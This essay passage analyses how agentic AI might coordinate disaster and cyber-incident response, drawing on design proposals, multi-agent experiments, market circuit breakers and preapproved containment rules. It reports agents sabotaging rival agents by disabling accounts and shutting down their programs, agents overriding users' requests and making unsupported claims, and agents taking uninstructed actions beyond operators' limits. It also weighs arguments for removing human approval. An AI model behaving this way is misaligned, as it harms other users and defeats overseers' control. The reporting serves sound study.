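In *Disaster Management in the Era of Agentic AI Systems*, Li, Ma and colleagues at Texas A&M University (2025) propose a machine orchestrator called Disaster Copilot. They observe that specialized AI tools have often made coordination harder, because each tool produces results in its own format, at its own resolution and on its own schedule. An emergency manager with a flood forecast and a road model may still be unable to tell which evacuation routes will stay dry.

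Their design centers on a task planner, a large language model that can also interpret images, audio and video. Each specialist program, or sub-agent, registers a description of what it does, what input it needs and what it returns. When an official makes a request, the planner uses these descriptions to break it into subtasks and work out which ones depend on others. It assigns the subtasks, checks that each result has the expected format, stores the results in a shared memory and combines them into an answer.

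Suppose an official asks how deep the water would be on Houston's roads in a hurricane like Harvey. One sub-agent retrieves the flood depths from Harvey. Another runs a flood model on them to estimate depths in the new storm, and a third applies those estimates to the road network to identify the roads at risk.

The design has seven specialist sub-agents for early warning, risk analysis, situational awareness, damage assessment, logistics, evacuation and misinformation. An eighth looks up official guidance and research. Each specialist can choose among several models, so the damage sub-agent might use a detailed model for sharp satellite images and a cruder one for blurred or outdated images. The shared memory also keeps past decisions, which helps an agency retain what it has learned when experienced staff leave. If a field team loses its connection, a smaller language model on a phone or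 tablet takes over the planning.

Agencies would introduce the system in three phases, with staff doing less of the work in each, though people keep the final authority. At first, staff only observe what individual tools recommend and practice overriding them. Agencies then connect two or three tools and rewrite their procedures so that a forecast crossing a threshold can help trigger an evacuation decision. In the last phase, staff leave complex analysis to the system and concentrate on strategy, ethics and local context, though they can still challenge its conclusions.

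Li and colleagues illustrate the design with an imagined hurricane, in which the system does more than advise. After a responder uploads drone images of a bridge, one sub-agent reports that the bridge is impassable, and others automatically recalculate routes for rescue teams and supply convoys. Li and colleagues don't mention anyone approving the new routes, although a mistake could send a convoy into floodwater.

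The paper presents a vision and reports no working system, test or data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sub-agents may fail in conditions unlike those in their training data, which is a serious weakness for a system meant for disasters. They also consider simple confidence scores inadequate for explaining recommendations on which lives depend.

Disaster Copilot would probably help most with the common picture. In the hospital case, a planner with access to both the smoke forecast and the ambulance plan could detect that they conflict. It could identify what the isolated workstation was for only if the hospital had recorded this somewhere the planner could search. The design is less convincing on settling conflicts, because it treats fragmentation mainly as a problem of sharing data. The hospital's security and clinical managers could look at the same screen and still disagree about reconnecting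 the workstation.

### A commercial command tool

Leidos, an American technology contractor, and the chip company NVIDIA are developing a tool with a similar structure, called C2AI. Sustainability HQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike* reports Leidos's account of how it would handle a gas explosion. One agent transcribes emergency calls, and an orchestration agent passes the transcripts to another that extracts locations and injuries. Other agents monitor the city's cameras. A planning agent uses FEMA's or the agency's own doctrine to propose which vehicles to send, and the incident commander approves or revises the plan.

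Leidos intends to show the results in the Team Awareness Kit, a map and messaging application with 70,000 users in military, federal, state and local agencies. This could make adoption much easier, since responders would not have to learn a new program during an emergency.

The account gives no response times, error rates or field results. It is promotional, yet its commander predicts the fire's growth better than the software does. When embers appear on camera, the planning agent adds one fire truck to its plan. The commander expects the fire to grow and orders another engine and a ladder truck, and moments later the fire is visible on five floors.

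### How well teams of AI agents coordinate

Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured AI systems against each other on software, office and everyday tasks. They therefore cannot show whether an orchestrator would coordinate an emergency better than people would, but they do show some of what an orchestrator would have to get right.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the task, the separate agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results.

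Appointing a leader made little difference in a more open-ended project. In experiments reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups took assignments from a "CEO" agent, some had prescribed roles, and others were told only to form teams and work together. All the games were bad. Their interfaces were inscrutable, and they did not run at a playable speed.

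Another of Anthropic's tests resembles the problem of the blood laboratory. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but facts held by individual agents should have led the group to the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

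This favors a central planner, provided that facts such as the workstation's purpose reach it.

Agents with incompatible instructions behaved worse. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, agents began sabotaging their rivals, for example by disabling accounts or repeatedly shutting down the others' programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, but most trials with two older models ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the agents asked for a person to intervene. The newest models may therefore be able to recognize a conflict between two hospital policies, but they could not tell from that alone which policy should give way.

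### Why users might remove the human step

These weaknesses would not necessarily stop machines from taking over integration, because users may care more about delay than about mistakes. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases this argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, better software can at most double the system's speed.

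The faster a machine prepares decisions, the greater the speedup from removing the person who approves them. Suppose the machine takes *m* seconds to prepare a decision and the person takes *h* seconds to approve it. Removing the person makes the process (*h* + *m*) ÷ *m* times as fast. If each takes two minutes, the process becomes twice as fast. If better software cuts the machine's part to two seconds, removing the person makes the process 61 times as fast, even though the person still takes two minutes.

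Branwen's main example is "advanced chess," in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs suggested moves and people picked among them, much as Drexler wants leaders to choose from a menu of plans. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

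Branwen also argues that a system allowed to act can learn more than one that only advises, because it can choose what to find out. An orchestrator that controls a drone, for instance, could check whether a road is flooded without waiting for a report.

People also have limited attention. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, imagines founding a pizza company. He could control every policy himself until the company had a few hundred employees, but doing so would then take most of his attention. With thousands of employees, he would have to let them decide how to balance taste against health. To build a larger business empire, he would stop managing and invest in many companies run by other people. An emergency manager supervising more and more AI services would face the same problem even if none of their work were urgent.

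McCluskey cautiously concludes from this comparison that the burden of monitoring will tempt people to give AI systems broader goals. He sees weak evidence in the history of companies that they will postpone the riskiest delegation until after the systems surpass human ability. He expects human-level services of the kind Drexler describes to arrive between a few months and a decade before general AI systems with broad goals.

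The researcher Richard Ngo objects more directly to keeping such services under human control. McCluskey quotes his view that a system will be "very uncompetitive" if people must be able to understand what each module does and how the modules connect. McCluskey replies that understandable parts can be easier to repair and build on, and that better tools will help people understand more. But he is not willing to bet that these advantages will keep human-controlled services competitive.

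AI companies have their own reasons to encourage the change. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they are trying to build agents because agents make business sense and users want them.

This argument is much stronger for trading than for firefighting. A trading firm that has a person approve every trade loses money to firms that don't, but a town's residents can't switch to a faster fire service. Emergency agencies do face some pressure to automate, because attackers use AI and the agencies are short of staff. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and saw signs that the pressure was leading them to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. An inquiry after a disaster might also ask why a correct warning was held up for human approval.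 But a legislature can still require that approval, and no rival will put the agency out of business for complying. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption, though he expects the pressure to remain.

People could still help set the strategy even if they were not involved in each action. McCluskey suggests that a trading system could finish learning, and settle its strategy with people's help, before it makes any trades. Chess players who now prepare openings contribute in a similar way, but their role ends when the game begins.

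### Fermat's Last Theorem as a test

In one mathematics project, machines did most of the coordination. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a proof of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof is 13 million lines long. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and one researcher occasionally set priorities, such as by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

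Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on, so agents could see what remained to be proved. They also checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. About an hour and a half before the proof was complete, one agent objected to a result that another had approved, and the second agent rechecked its reasoning and found the mistake.

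In a later experiment, the researchers did even less. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. Under ICS, with five subordinates per supervisor, 999 helpers would need about 250 supervisors. These helpers used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, so they could coordinate without sending everything through the lead. An automatic classifier, in a role similar to a safety officer's, checked every command and file edit before it ran.

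The second team did have a head start. The researchers gave it 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results that the first team had already proved, so the agents started with much of the problem already divided up. People also set the aim when OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reports that the company's mathematicians directed the agents.

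The five integrating functions were much easier to automate in the August project than they would be in an emergency.

| Function | In the August proof | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a common picture | The graph showed every statement and whether it had a proof | Important facts may be missing, late or known only to one person |
| Setting priorities | Agents did most of this, with occasional instructions from a researcher | Officials must weigh harms to different people |
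| Assigning resources | Agents chose tasks from the graph | Crews and vehicles belong to separate agencies |
| Settling conflicts | Agents raised objections, and Lean rejected invalid proofs | Agencies may disagree about what matters most |
| Authorizing or stopping action | Individual proofs needed no human approval | Actions may need legal authority and can cause deaths |

The biggest difference is that Lean can check a proof, while nobody can check an evacuation plan that way. Even after an evacuation, it is hard to know whether another plan would have saved more people. Mistakes in the proof also did little harm. Failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding routine code, whereas a failed evacuation leaves very little that anyone can reuse.

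The agents also worked on a fixed problem, Fermat's Last Theorem, and followed a proof that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had completed in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to produce a computer-checked proof, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result is strong evidence that machines can coordinate a huge amount of work toward a fixed goal, but much weaker evidence that they can choose among goals while the situation changes.

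Some emergency work is easy to check, though. Software can test whether two plans rely on the same ambulance, or whether a proposed route crosses a road the current map shows as flooded. Machines could probably take over this part of integration soon. In the hospital case, such a check could have stopped the ambulances.

### A central planner that agencies can ignore

A central orchestrator is a single point of failure. In Disaster Copilot, the planner passes results between sub-agents through the shared memory. The check Li and colleagues describe compares each result with an expected format, so an incorrect flood map in that format could pass and cause errors in the evacuation and logistics sub-agents' work. The backup planner on a tablet protects against a lost connection but offers little protection against an error it received before the connection failed.

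Adding copies of the same orchestrator would not help much either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests in a single run, and it accepted 117. Supporters of machine integration can fairly answer that a lone human commander has the same weakness. An agency could keep a different model in reserve, with its own sources of information, just as ICS has qualified deputies.

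Agencies may also refuse to obey an orchestrator, just as the internet registries could have refused to block Conficker's domains. If the orchestrator had a good record, some agencies might be persuaded to obey it, but a health authority might still keep its last ambulance for its own residents, however good the regional plan was.

Competition does little to overcome this refusal, because it acts on each agency separately. The power company, the health authority and the hospital can each remove people from their own procedures without asking the others. Each would then have its own orchestrator serving its own interests. Paliskara and colleagues found that separate agents did worse than a shared one in every environment they tested. Agencies could therefore replace their human coordinators with machines and still have no person or machine to coordinate work between them.

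## The view that people should decide in advance and machines act within limits

Agencies that would never take orders from a shared orchestrator might still agree, months ahead, on rules for their own software to follow. People would do much of the integrating before the emergency by deciding which policies override which. During the emergency, software or a duty officer would act at once, but only within limits people had set, and people would review the results afterward. Competing American stock exchanges have had common rules of this kind since 1988. In the autumn of 2026, American security agencies recommended parts of this approach for computer systems.

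### The guidance of autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned organizations about attackers who use large language models to automate stages of a break-in. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers exploit the same kinds of weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. Along with routine advice on patches and permissions, CISA tells organizations to name authorized users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. It also wants them to write and rehearse playbooks, or step-by-step plans for particular kinds of attack.

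Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, correctly read CISA's alert as a call to authorize containment in advance, but the authorization apparently goes to people. Staff would no longer have to wait for a manager's permission, but somebody would still have to be on duty to act. Letting software act goes further than CISA's advice. Testing matters whether people or software act, because a hospital that has never deliberately disconnected its blood laboratory doesn't know what else will stop working.

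*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, comes closer to automation. Its voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test advanced AI agents, and they cover incidents in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. It recommends that each organization have a policy setting out its intended responses to defined scenarios, and the means to enforce that policy automatically. It also recommends agreeing on criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, running drills, and giving outsiders a way to report problems.

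In those incidents the AI agent causes the emergency, whereas the hospital's four services respond to one, but the organizational work is much the same. If managers have already defined a severe incident, the night shift does not have to debate the definition during one. NSA (2026) encourages all organizations that use such systems to adopt the practices.

Both documents use "super intelligence," or SI, for what most people call AI. President Donald Trump ordered the change of term on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, and that some agencies still write AI. The October practices define an SI agent as a system that can take in information and act autonomously toward a specified goal,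 so it does not have to outperform people at anything.

### What a preapproved action must state

"Isolate infected machines" is too vague to be a preapproved action. Staff would not know how strong the evidence must be, how long the isolation lasts or whom to call if it goes wrong. A usable rule has seven parts, which the hospital might fill in as follows for its blood laboratory.

| Part | Invented rule for the blood laboratory |
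|---|---|
| Trigger | The security service finds known malicious code on a workstation, and the machine has contacted an address on the national team's warning list |
| Permitted act | Block all the machine's connections except those it needs for cross-matching |
| Area | The laboratory's workstations, one at a time |
| Duration | 30 minutes, unless the security lead extends it |
| How to undo it | The shift supervisor restores the connections from a console that works without the hospital network |
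| Who can stop it | The security lead or the senior doctor on duty |
| Review | The next working day after each use, and once a year for the rule itself |

The rule here permits a narrower action than full isolation because the people who wrote it asked the laboratory what its machines were for. Writing the rule lets people build a technician's local knowledge into the response months before anyone needs it.

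Limits on area and duration reduce the damage when the trigger is wrong. The power to stop the action does too, but organizations often don't make clear who has it. For example, one program adapts incident command to cyberattacks on industrial equipment, and ISASecure (2024) noted that the program's templates needed to clarify who makes the final decision and when executives must approve it.

The yearly review catches changes that nobody realized were relevant to the rule. For example, a rule written in January may cut off a new blood analyzer that the laboratory buys in March.

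In terms of the five integrating functions, this rule authorizes an action and settles one conflict, between the hospital's security and clinical policies. It adds almost nothing to the common picture, so the supply service would still be sending ambulances toward the smoke.

### When to act without asking

A trigger has to specify how likely a real attack must be before anyone acts on an alert. Suppose the probability is *p*. Acting on a false alarm costs *C*, and waiting during a real attack costs *L*. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when

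*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

The following figures are invented. If isolating a healthy laptop costs $500 and leaving an infected one connected costs $50,000, the threshold for isolating a laptop is 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1%. If closing the whole hospital network needlessly costs $2 million and waiting during a real attack costs $5 million, the threshold for closing the network is 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%.

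A threshold of 1% would save money overall, even though 99 of every 100 isolations at that level would hit healthy laptops. Those 99 mistakes would cost $49,500 in total, and the one correct isolation would save $50,000. Microsoft's software is far more cautious, with a target of being right 99 times in 100. One possible reason is that the formula counts each mistake separately. Isolating a hundred laptops on the same morning could close a clinic, and staff whose laptops are repeatedly isolated may ask for the software to be removed.

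The formula also assumes that a justified action costs nothing, but closing the network disrupts the hospital even when the attackers are real. If the closure costs $2 million whether or not there is an attack, and prevents the whole $5 million loss when there is one, it is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ *L*, which is 40%. If it prevents half the loss, the threshold rises to 80%. The laptop's threshold barely changes, staying at 1% in the first case and reaching 2% in the second. The hospital can therefore preapprove isolating laptops on rough estimates, but its experts would have to agree on much better estimates before preapproving closure of the network.

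Limiting an action can make weaker evidence enough to justify it. Closing one wing's network for half an hour might cost only $100,000. If the closure still prevented $2 million of damage, the basic formula would give a threshold of about 5%.

Costs can also change between the day people write a rule and the day software applies it. Suppose that needlessly losing the laboratory's workstation costs $5,000 on an ordinary day and $500,000 when burn patients are arriving, while an infected workstation costs $50,000 in both cases. The threshold is then about 9% on the ordinary day and 91% on the day of the fire. The hospital could write both thresholds into the rule and switch to the higher one when it declares an emergency, but this requires someone to foresee the need and someone to declare the emergency in time.

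### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have used automatic action within preset limits for decades. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell 1,000 points in 20 minutes, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, and then recovered much of the loss.

That afternoon a fund manager was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 stock index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the fund's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the first contracts and then began selling them. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. *The Flash Crash*, a study of high-frequency trading, quotes the regulators' finding that by 2:45:28 p.m. outstanding buy orders had fallen to fewer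 than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At that second, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed none of them. The price had just reached its low for the day. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

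CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the rally by letting traders supply the missing orders. It had an interest in this explanation because it was urging regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. We cannot tell from one episode what the price would have done without the pause, and a safeguard that operates only at extreme prices will sometimes come just before a rebound anyway. Still, the timing supports CME Group's account. The fund sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising, so the recovery did not depend on the fund stopping.

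Nobody at the exchange had to decide during the crash whether to pause trading, because people had made that decision when they set the trigger. The pause lasted five seconds, which gave traders hardly any time to think about why prices were falling but was long enough for new orders to arrive.

### Common rules for all the exchanges

No pause in share trading covered every market. At about 2:40 p.m. the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped automatic trading in some stocks for a minute or two, but it handled only about a quarter of the trading in the companies it listed. Its chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said in CNNMoney's *What hit the market?* (2010) that the other markets were "free to trade around us."

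In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock exchanges, approved a rule requiring them all to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In 2012 regulators adopted a further plan, limit up-limit down, which halts trading in a stock when its price moves a set percentage outside its recent range. They revised it after 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell more than 1,000 points within minutes of opening. Fortune (2016) reports that the revision changed how exchanges set some reference prices at the start of the day, partly to prevent needless pauses.

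The exchanges also rewrote their older rule for the market as a whole. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) describes a rule that contains most of the parts of a good preapproved action. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading in all American stocks and stock options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% does the same. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. Auctions on the main exchanges restart trading afterward. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

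This rule stopped the market four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the index had fallen 7% one second after the opening bell. The working group, made up of exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, most of its members had helped to run the rule, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The record is good evidence that exchanges can apply such a rule together at short notice, but weaker evidence that halts reduce losses, which depend largely on the news.

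An earlier version of the rule did worse. On 27 October 1997, the first time exchanges used it, a 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes. SEC staff found that prices fell rapidly once trading resumed and reached the next trigger, at 550 points, within 24 minutes. That closed the market half an hour early. The first trigger was a fall of only about 4.5%. In 2021 the working group rejected a 5% trigger for stocks because of the industry's experience with triggers that were too low.

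### Emergencies that depart from the script

Real emergencies rarely match the ones people planned for, and few hospitals would plan for a break-in on the day of a wildfire. Even the market-wide rule did not take effect on 6 May 2010, because prices did not fall far enough to trigger it. Planners may also overestimate how prepared they are. Kathy Hsu writes in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a completed assessment cannot show whether an organization's current defenses and response procedures will work together.

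The best reply is that a trigger can specify an effect without specifying its cause. The people who set the 7% trigger in 2012 did not have to foresee a pandemic, since the rule applies to a fall of that size whatever the reason. Similarly, a hospital's rule for the loss of cross-matching could cover an attack, a flood or a failed software update. Planners do not need to cover every case, because anything outside the limits goes to a person, as it would have without the rule.

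Deciding in advance works best when the permitted action is fairly harmless almost regardless of what caused the problem. Stopping trade for 15 minutes usually meets this condition, unlike disconnecting a laboratory, where the harm depends on who needs blood that afternoon. An effect-based trigger also would not resolve whether the hospital should treat the new casualties or send its own patients away. A preapproved action might usefully hold the ambulances for ten minutes, but officials would still have to make that choice.

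Practice can reveal some gaps. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans alone do not prepare them for an attack. The exchanges' experience supports this. In 2019, while preparing to test how they would reopen the day after a 20% fall, they discovered that the main exchanges had different plans. They agreed on a standard procedure in March 2020, the month the market halted four times.

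### Colliding rules and deliberate false alarms

Actions that are safe on their own can cause harm when combined. If two neighboring hospitals each had a rule to send their ambulances to the other when their own network failed, an attack on both networks would have ambulances driving back and forth between them. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from SIFMA, an American trade group for securities firms, describes how the trouble moved from futures to shares after the five-second pause. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their trading systems as prices fell. Each firm was protecting itself, but the pauses left fewer buyers in the market. The regulators' report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*, noted that many traders used their own versions of a pause.

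The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of rules. Twenty preapproved actions make 190 pairs to check, and forty make 780, without counting combinations of three or more. Software can check many of these pairs if all the rules are in one place and in a common format. Agencies can also agree on a shared limit, such as letting only one hospital in a region turn ambulances away unless a regional officer allows a second.

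Exchanges have resolved conflicts of this kind. Before three of the halts in March 2020, E-mini futures had hit their overnight limit of a 5% fall, while stocks halted only after a 7% fall. By October the Chicago exchange had raised its overnight limit to 7%. It also arranged for futures to resume five minutes before stocks after a halt, to give stock traders a price to go by. About 45 people, including exchange representatives, regulators and advisers from trading firms, attended the meetings that led to these changes.

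Emergency agencies would find this harder. The exchanges trade much the same things and have a regulator that can approve rules for all of them. A power company, a university and a health authority have no common regulator, so someone would have to persuade each of them to list its automatic actions and change the ones that conflict. Under this view, organizations would therefore still need an integrating layer between them, though most of its work would come before the emergency.

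A false trigger is a simpler way for a good rule to go wrong. On 3 June 2024, a technical problem with the published price bands caused numerous mistaken trading halts on the NYSE, including in shares of Chipotle and Abbott Laboratories. The halts took more than an hour to resolve (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). An attacker who knows a trigger can also set it off on purpose. Criminals who could not get through the hospital's defenses might plant convincing signs of a break-in so that the hospital closes its own network.

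Requiring two independent signals makes this harder. Under the laboratory rule, an attacker would have to fake both the malicious code and the suspicious connection. The hospital can also keep its exact thresholds secret, which exchanges cannot do because traders need to know them. A cap on repeated use limits the damage, but an attacker could use up the permitted action with a decoy and then begin the real attack. After the first use, the rule should therefore send the next alert to a person immediately.

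The strongest reply is to preapprove only actions that would be tolerable even if an enemy chose when they happened. The threshold formula is not enough by itself, because past rates of false alarms are no guide once someone is producing the alarms deliberately. Being tricked into isolating a laptop is tolerable because it costs the hospital $500, but being tricked into closing the whole network is not, because it costs $2 million and could happen at the worst moment for patients. A hospital that accepts this reply would let software isolate laptops but have a person approve closing the network, even when the alert is well above the 29% threshold.

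## Whether people can keep up with speed and volume

If a hospital lets only a person close its network, that person has to answer before the attackers finish. They may fail to do so because of delay, where even a single decision takes longer than the attack, or overload, where each decision is quick but so many arrive together that they have to queue. These problems need different remedies. Adding a second analyst can halve the time it takes to clear a backlog of alerts, but three phone calls that have to happen in order take just as long however many people are on duty.

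### A 45-minute chain of approval

Intruders who get into one computer usually try to move to others. Security companies call the time between first access and that move the breakout time. Announcing its 2026 Global Threat Report, the American security company CrowdStrike (2026) said the breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes. The company says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year. CrowdStrike sells automated defenses, so it has an interest in stressing speed, and the intrusions its analysts track may not be typical.

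Suppose that at the hospital an analyst needs 10 minutes to decide whether an alert is real, 15 to reach whoever is responsible for the machine, and 20 to get approval to isolate it. At 45 minutes in total, the hospital would have finished about three minutes ahead of the average intruder in 2024, but 16 minutes behind the average intruder in 2025. It would probably do worse in practice, because the intruder's time is measured from first access and the analyst's only from when an alert appears.

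Preapproved containment removes the second and third steps. The remaining 10 minutes fit easily within the average breakout time of 29 minutes, so a person could still judge the alert in a typical case. But 10 minutes is 22 times as long as the fastest breakout. Even the software that isolated QNET's computer in 128 seconds would have taken almost five times as long as that breakout. For intrusions that fast, the protection has to be in place beforehand, such as a network that gives an office computer no route to the blood laboratory.

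A late decision is still worth making, because an intruder who controls two machines can do less harm than one who controls two hundred. In October 2026, News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reported experts' warnings that slow decisions in Japanese organizations were letting damage spread.

### The slower clock of an outbreak

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the problem grows. If cases double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by 2 to the power *d* ÷ *T*. For an outbreak that doubles every five days, a two-day delay multiplies cases by 2 to the power 0.4, or about 1.32, so the response starts with about 32% more cases.

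The 45-minute chain would add only 0.4% to the number of cases in the same outbreak. If a health ministry meets its partners once a day, as provincial officials did in Ituri, a question may wait up to 24 hours, which would add at most 15%. Longer delays would add far more. The first known patient in Ituri fell ill 19 days before laboratories confirmed the virus, and at this invented growth rate, cases would have risen almost fourteenfold in that time. The calculation assumes that growth is constant and that the response works equally well whenever it starts, but neither is quite true of a real epidemic.

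The same formula gives a rough comparison for a break-in, although intruders do not take over computers at a fixed doubling rate. If the number of compromised computers doubled every 29 minutes, a 45-minute delay would leave the hospital with nearly three times as many. Shortening a phone call from 15 minutes to five is therefore valuable in a break-in but makes almost no difference in an epidemic, where officials would do better to speed up decisions that take a week.

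Some decisions in computer security are slow too. In the first half of 2026, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use by attackers was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). People can usually schedule a repair within 80 days. They have much less time once somebody publishes a working demonstration of the attack. CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using such a demonstration began within 48 hours of its release.

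### Which functions need speed

Of the five integrating functions, authorizing or stopping action most clearly has to happen faster than people can confer, and only for narrow protective acts such as isolating a computer. Evacuating a hospital also needs authorization, but the evacuation itself takes longer than two minutes, so the decision doesn't have to be that fast.

The common picture has to keep pace with the fastest actions. If software isolates the blood laboratory's workstation at 4:10 p.m. and the ambulance dispatcher learns of it at 4:55, the dispatcher has spent 45 minutes sending patients to a laboratory that cannot match their blood. Software can record such changes immediately.

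Some resources need to be reassigned much faster than others. An ambulance may need a new destination within a minute, a fire crew within an hour or two, and a foreign epidemiologist within weeks. Priorities usually change more slowly than assignments. At five o'clock, for example, the hospital's managers have four hours before the smoke arrives, and taking twenty minutes to decide whether to evacuate would use only a twelfth of that time.

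Settling conflicts is hard because a conflict can appear as soon as software acts. The hospital's security and clinical policies conflict when the workstation goes offline, long before both managers can join a call. If the isolation lasts 30 minutes and staff can reverse it safely, the managers have that long to decide what happens next, even though the intruder might have needed only 27 seconds. People can therefore still settle conflicts themselves when a short, tolerable holding action is available. Otherwise, they have to settle the conflict beforehand or accept whatever the software does.

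The need for speed does not justify handing the whole defense to AI. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has warned that ideas for autonomous AI defenses are not mature enough to rely on, according to Alexander Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Because of this, Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

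### The surge of 2026

Overload is easiest to measure in the reporting of software flaws, because each flaw receives a CVE number. In June 2026, FIRST, the forum of response teams, raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 flaws. *Security Stagflation*, an essay from the Center for Internet Security, calculates that this would be 181 a day and argues that rising volume reduces the attention analysts can give each record.

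The forecast was much too low. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November, or about 316 a day, and another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150 (Cornelißen gives all three totals). In February, FIRST had expected a little over half as many as VulnCheck counted and advised organizations to check that they could handle that volume, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*. An organization that hired only enough analysts to match either forecast would have had too few by the autumn.

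AI at first accounted for less of the increase than headlines suggested. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) used data to the end of April to trace most of the unexpected growth to GitHub and VulnCheck. Both were assigning many more CVE numbers, often to flaws that other databases already listed. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was attributing most of what the company saw to AI-assisted searching.

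In its June update, FIRST named human capacity as the main limit. AI can find flaws faster than people can verify them, coordinate repairs and write the signatures that detect attacks. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that dips in the number of published flaws often happen because people are on vacation or ill.

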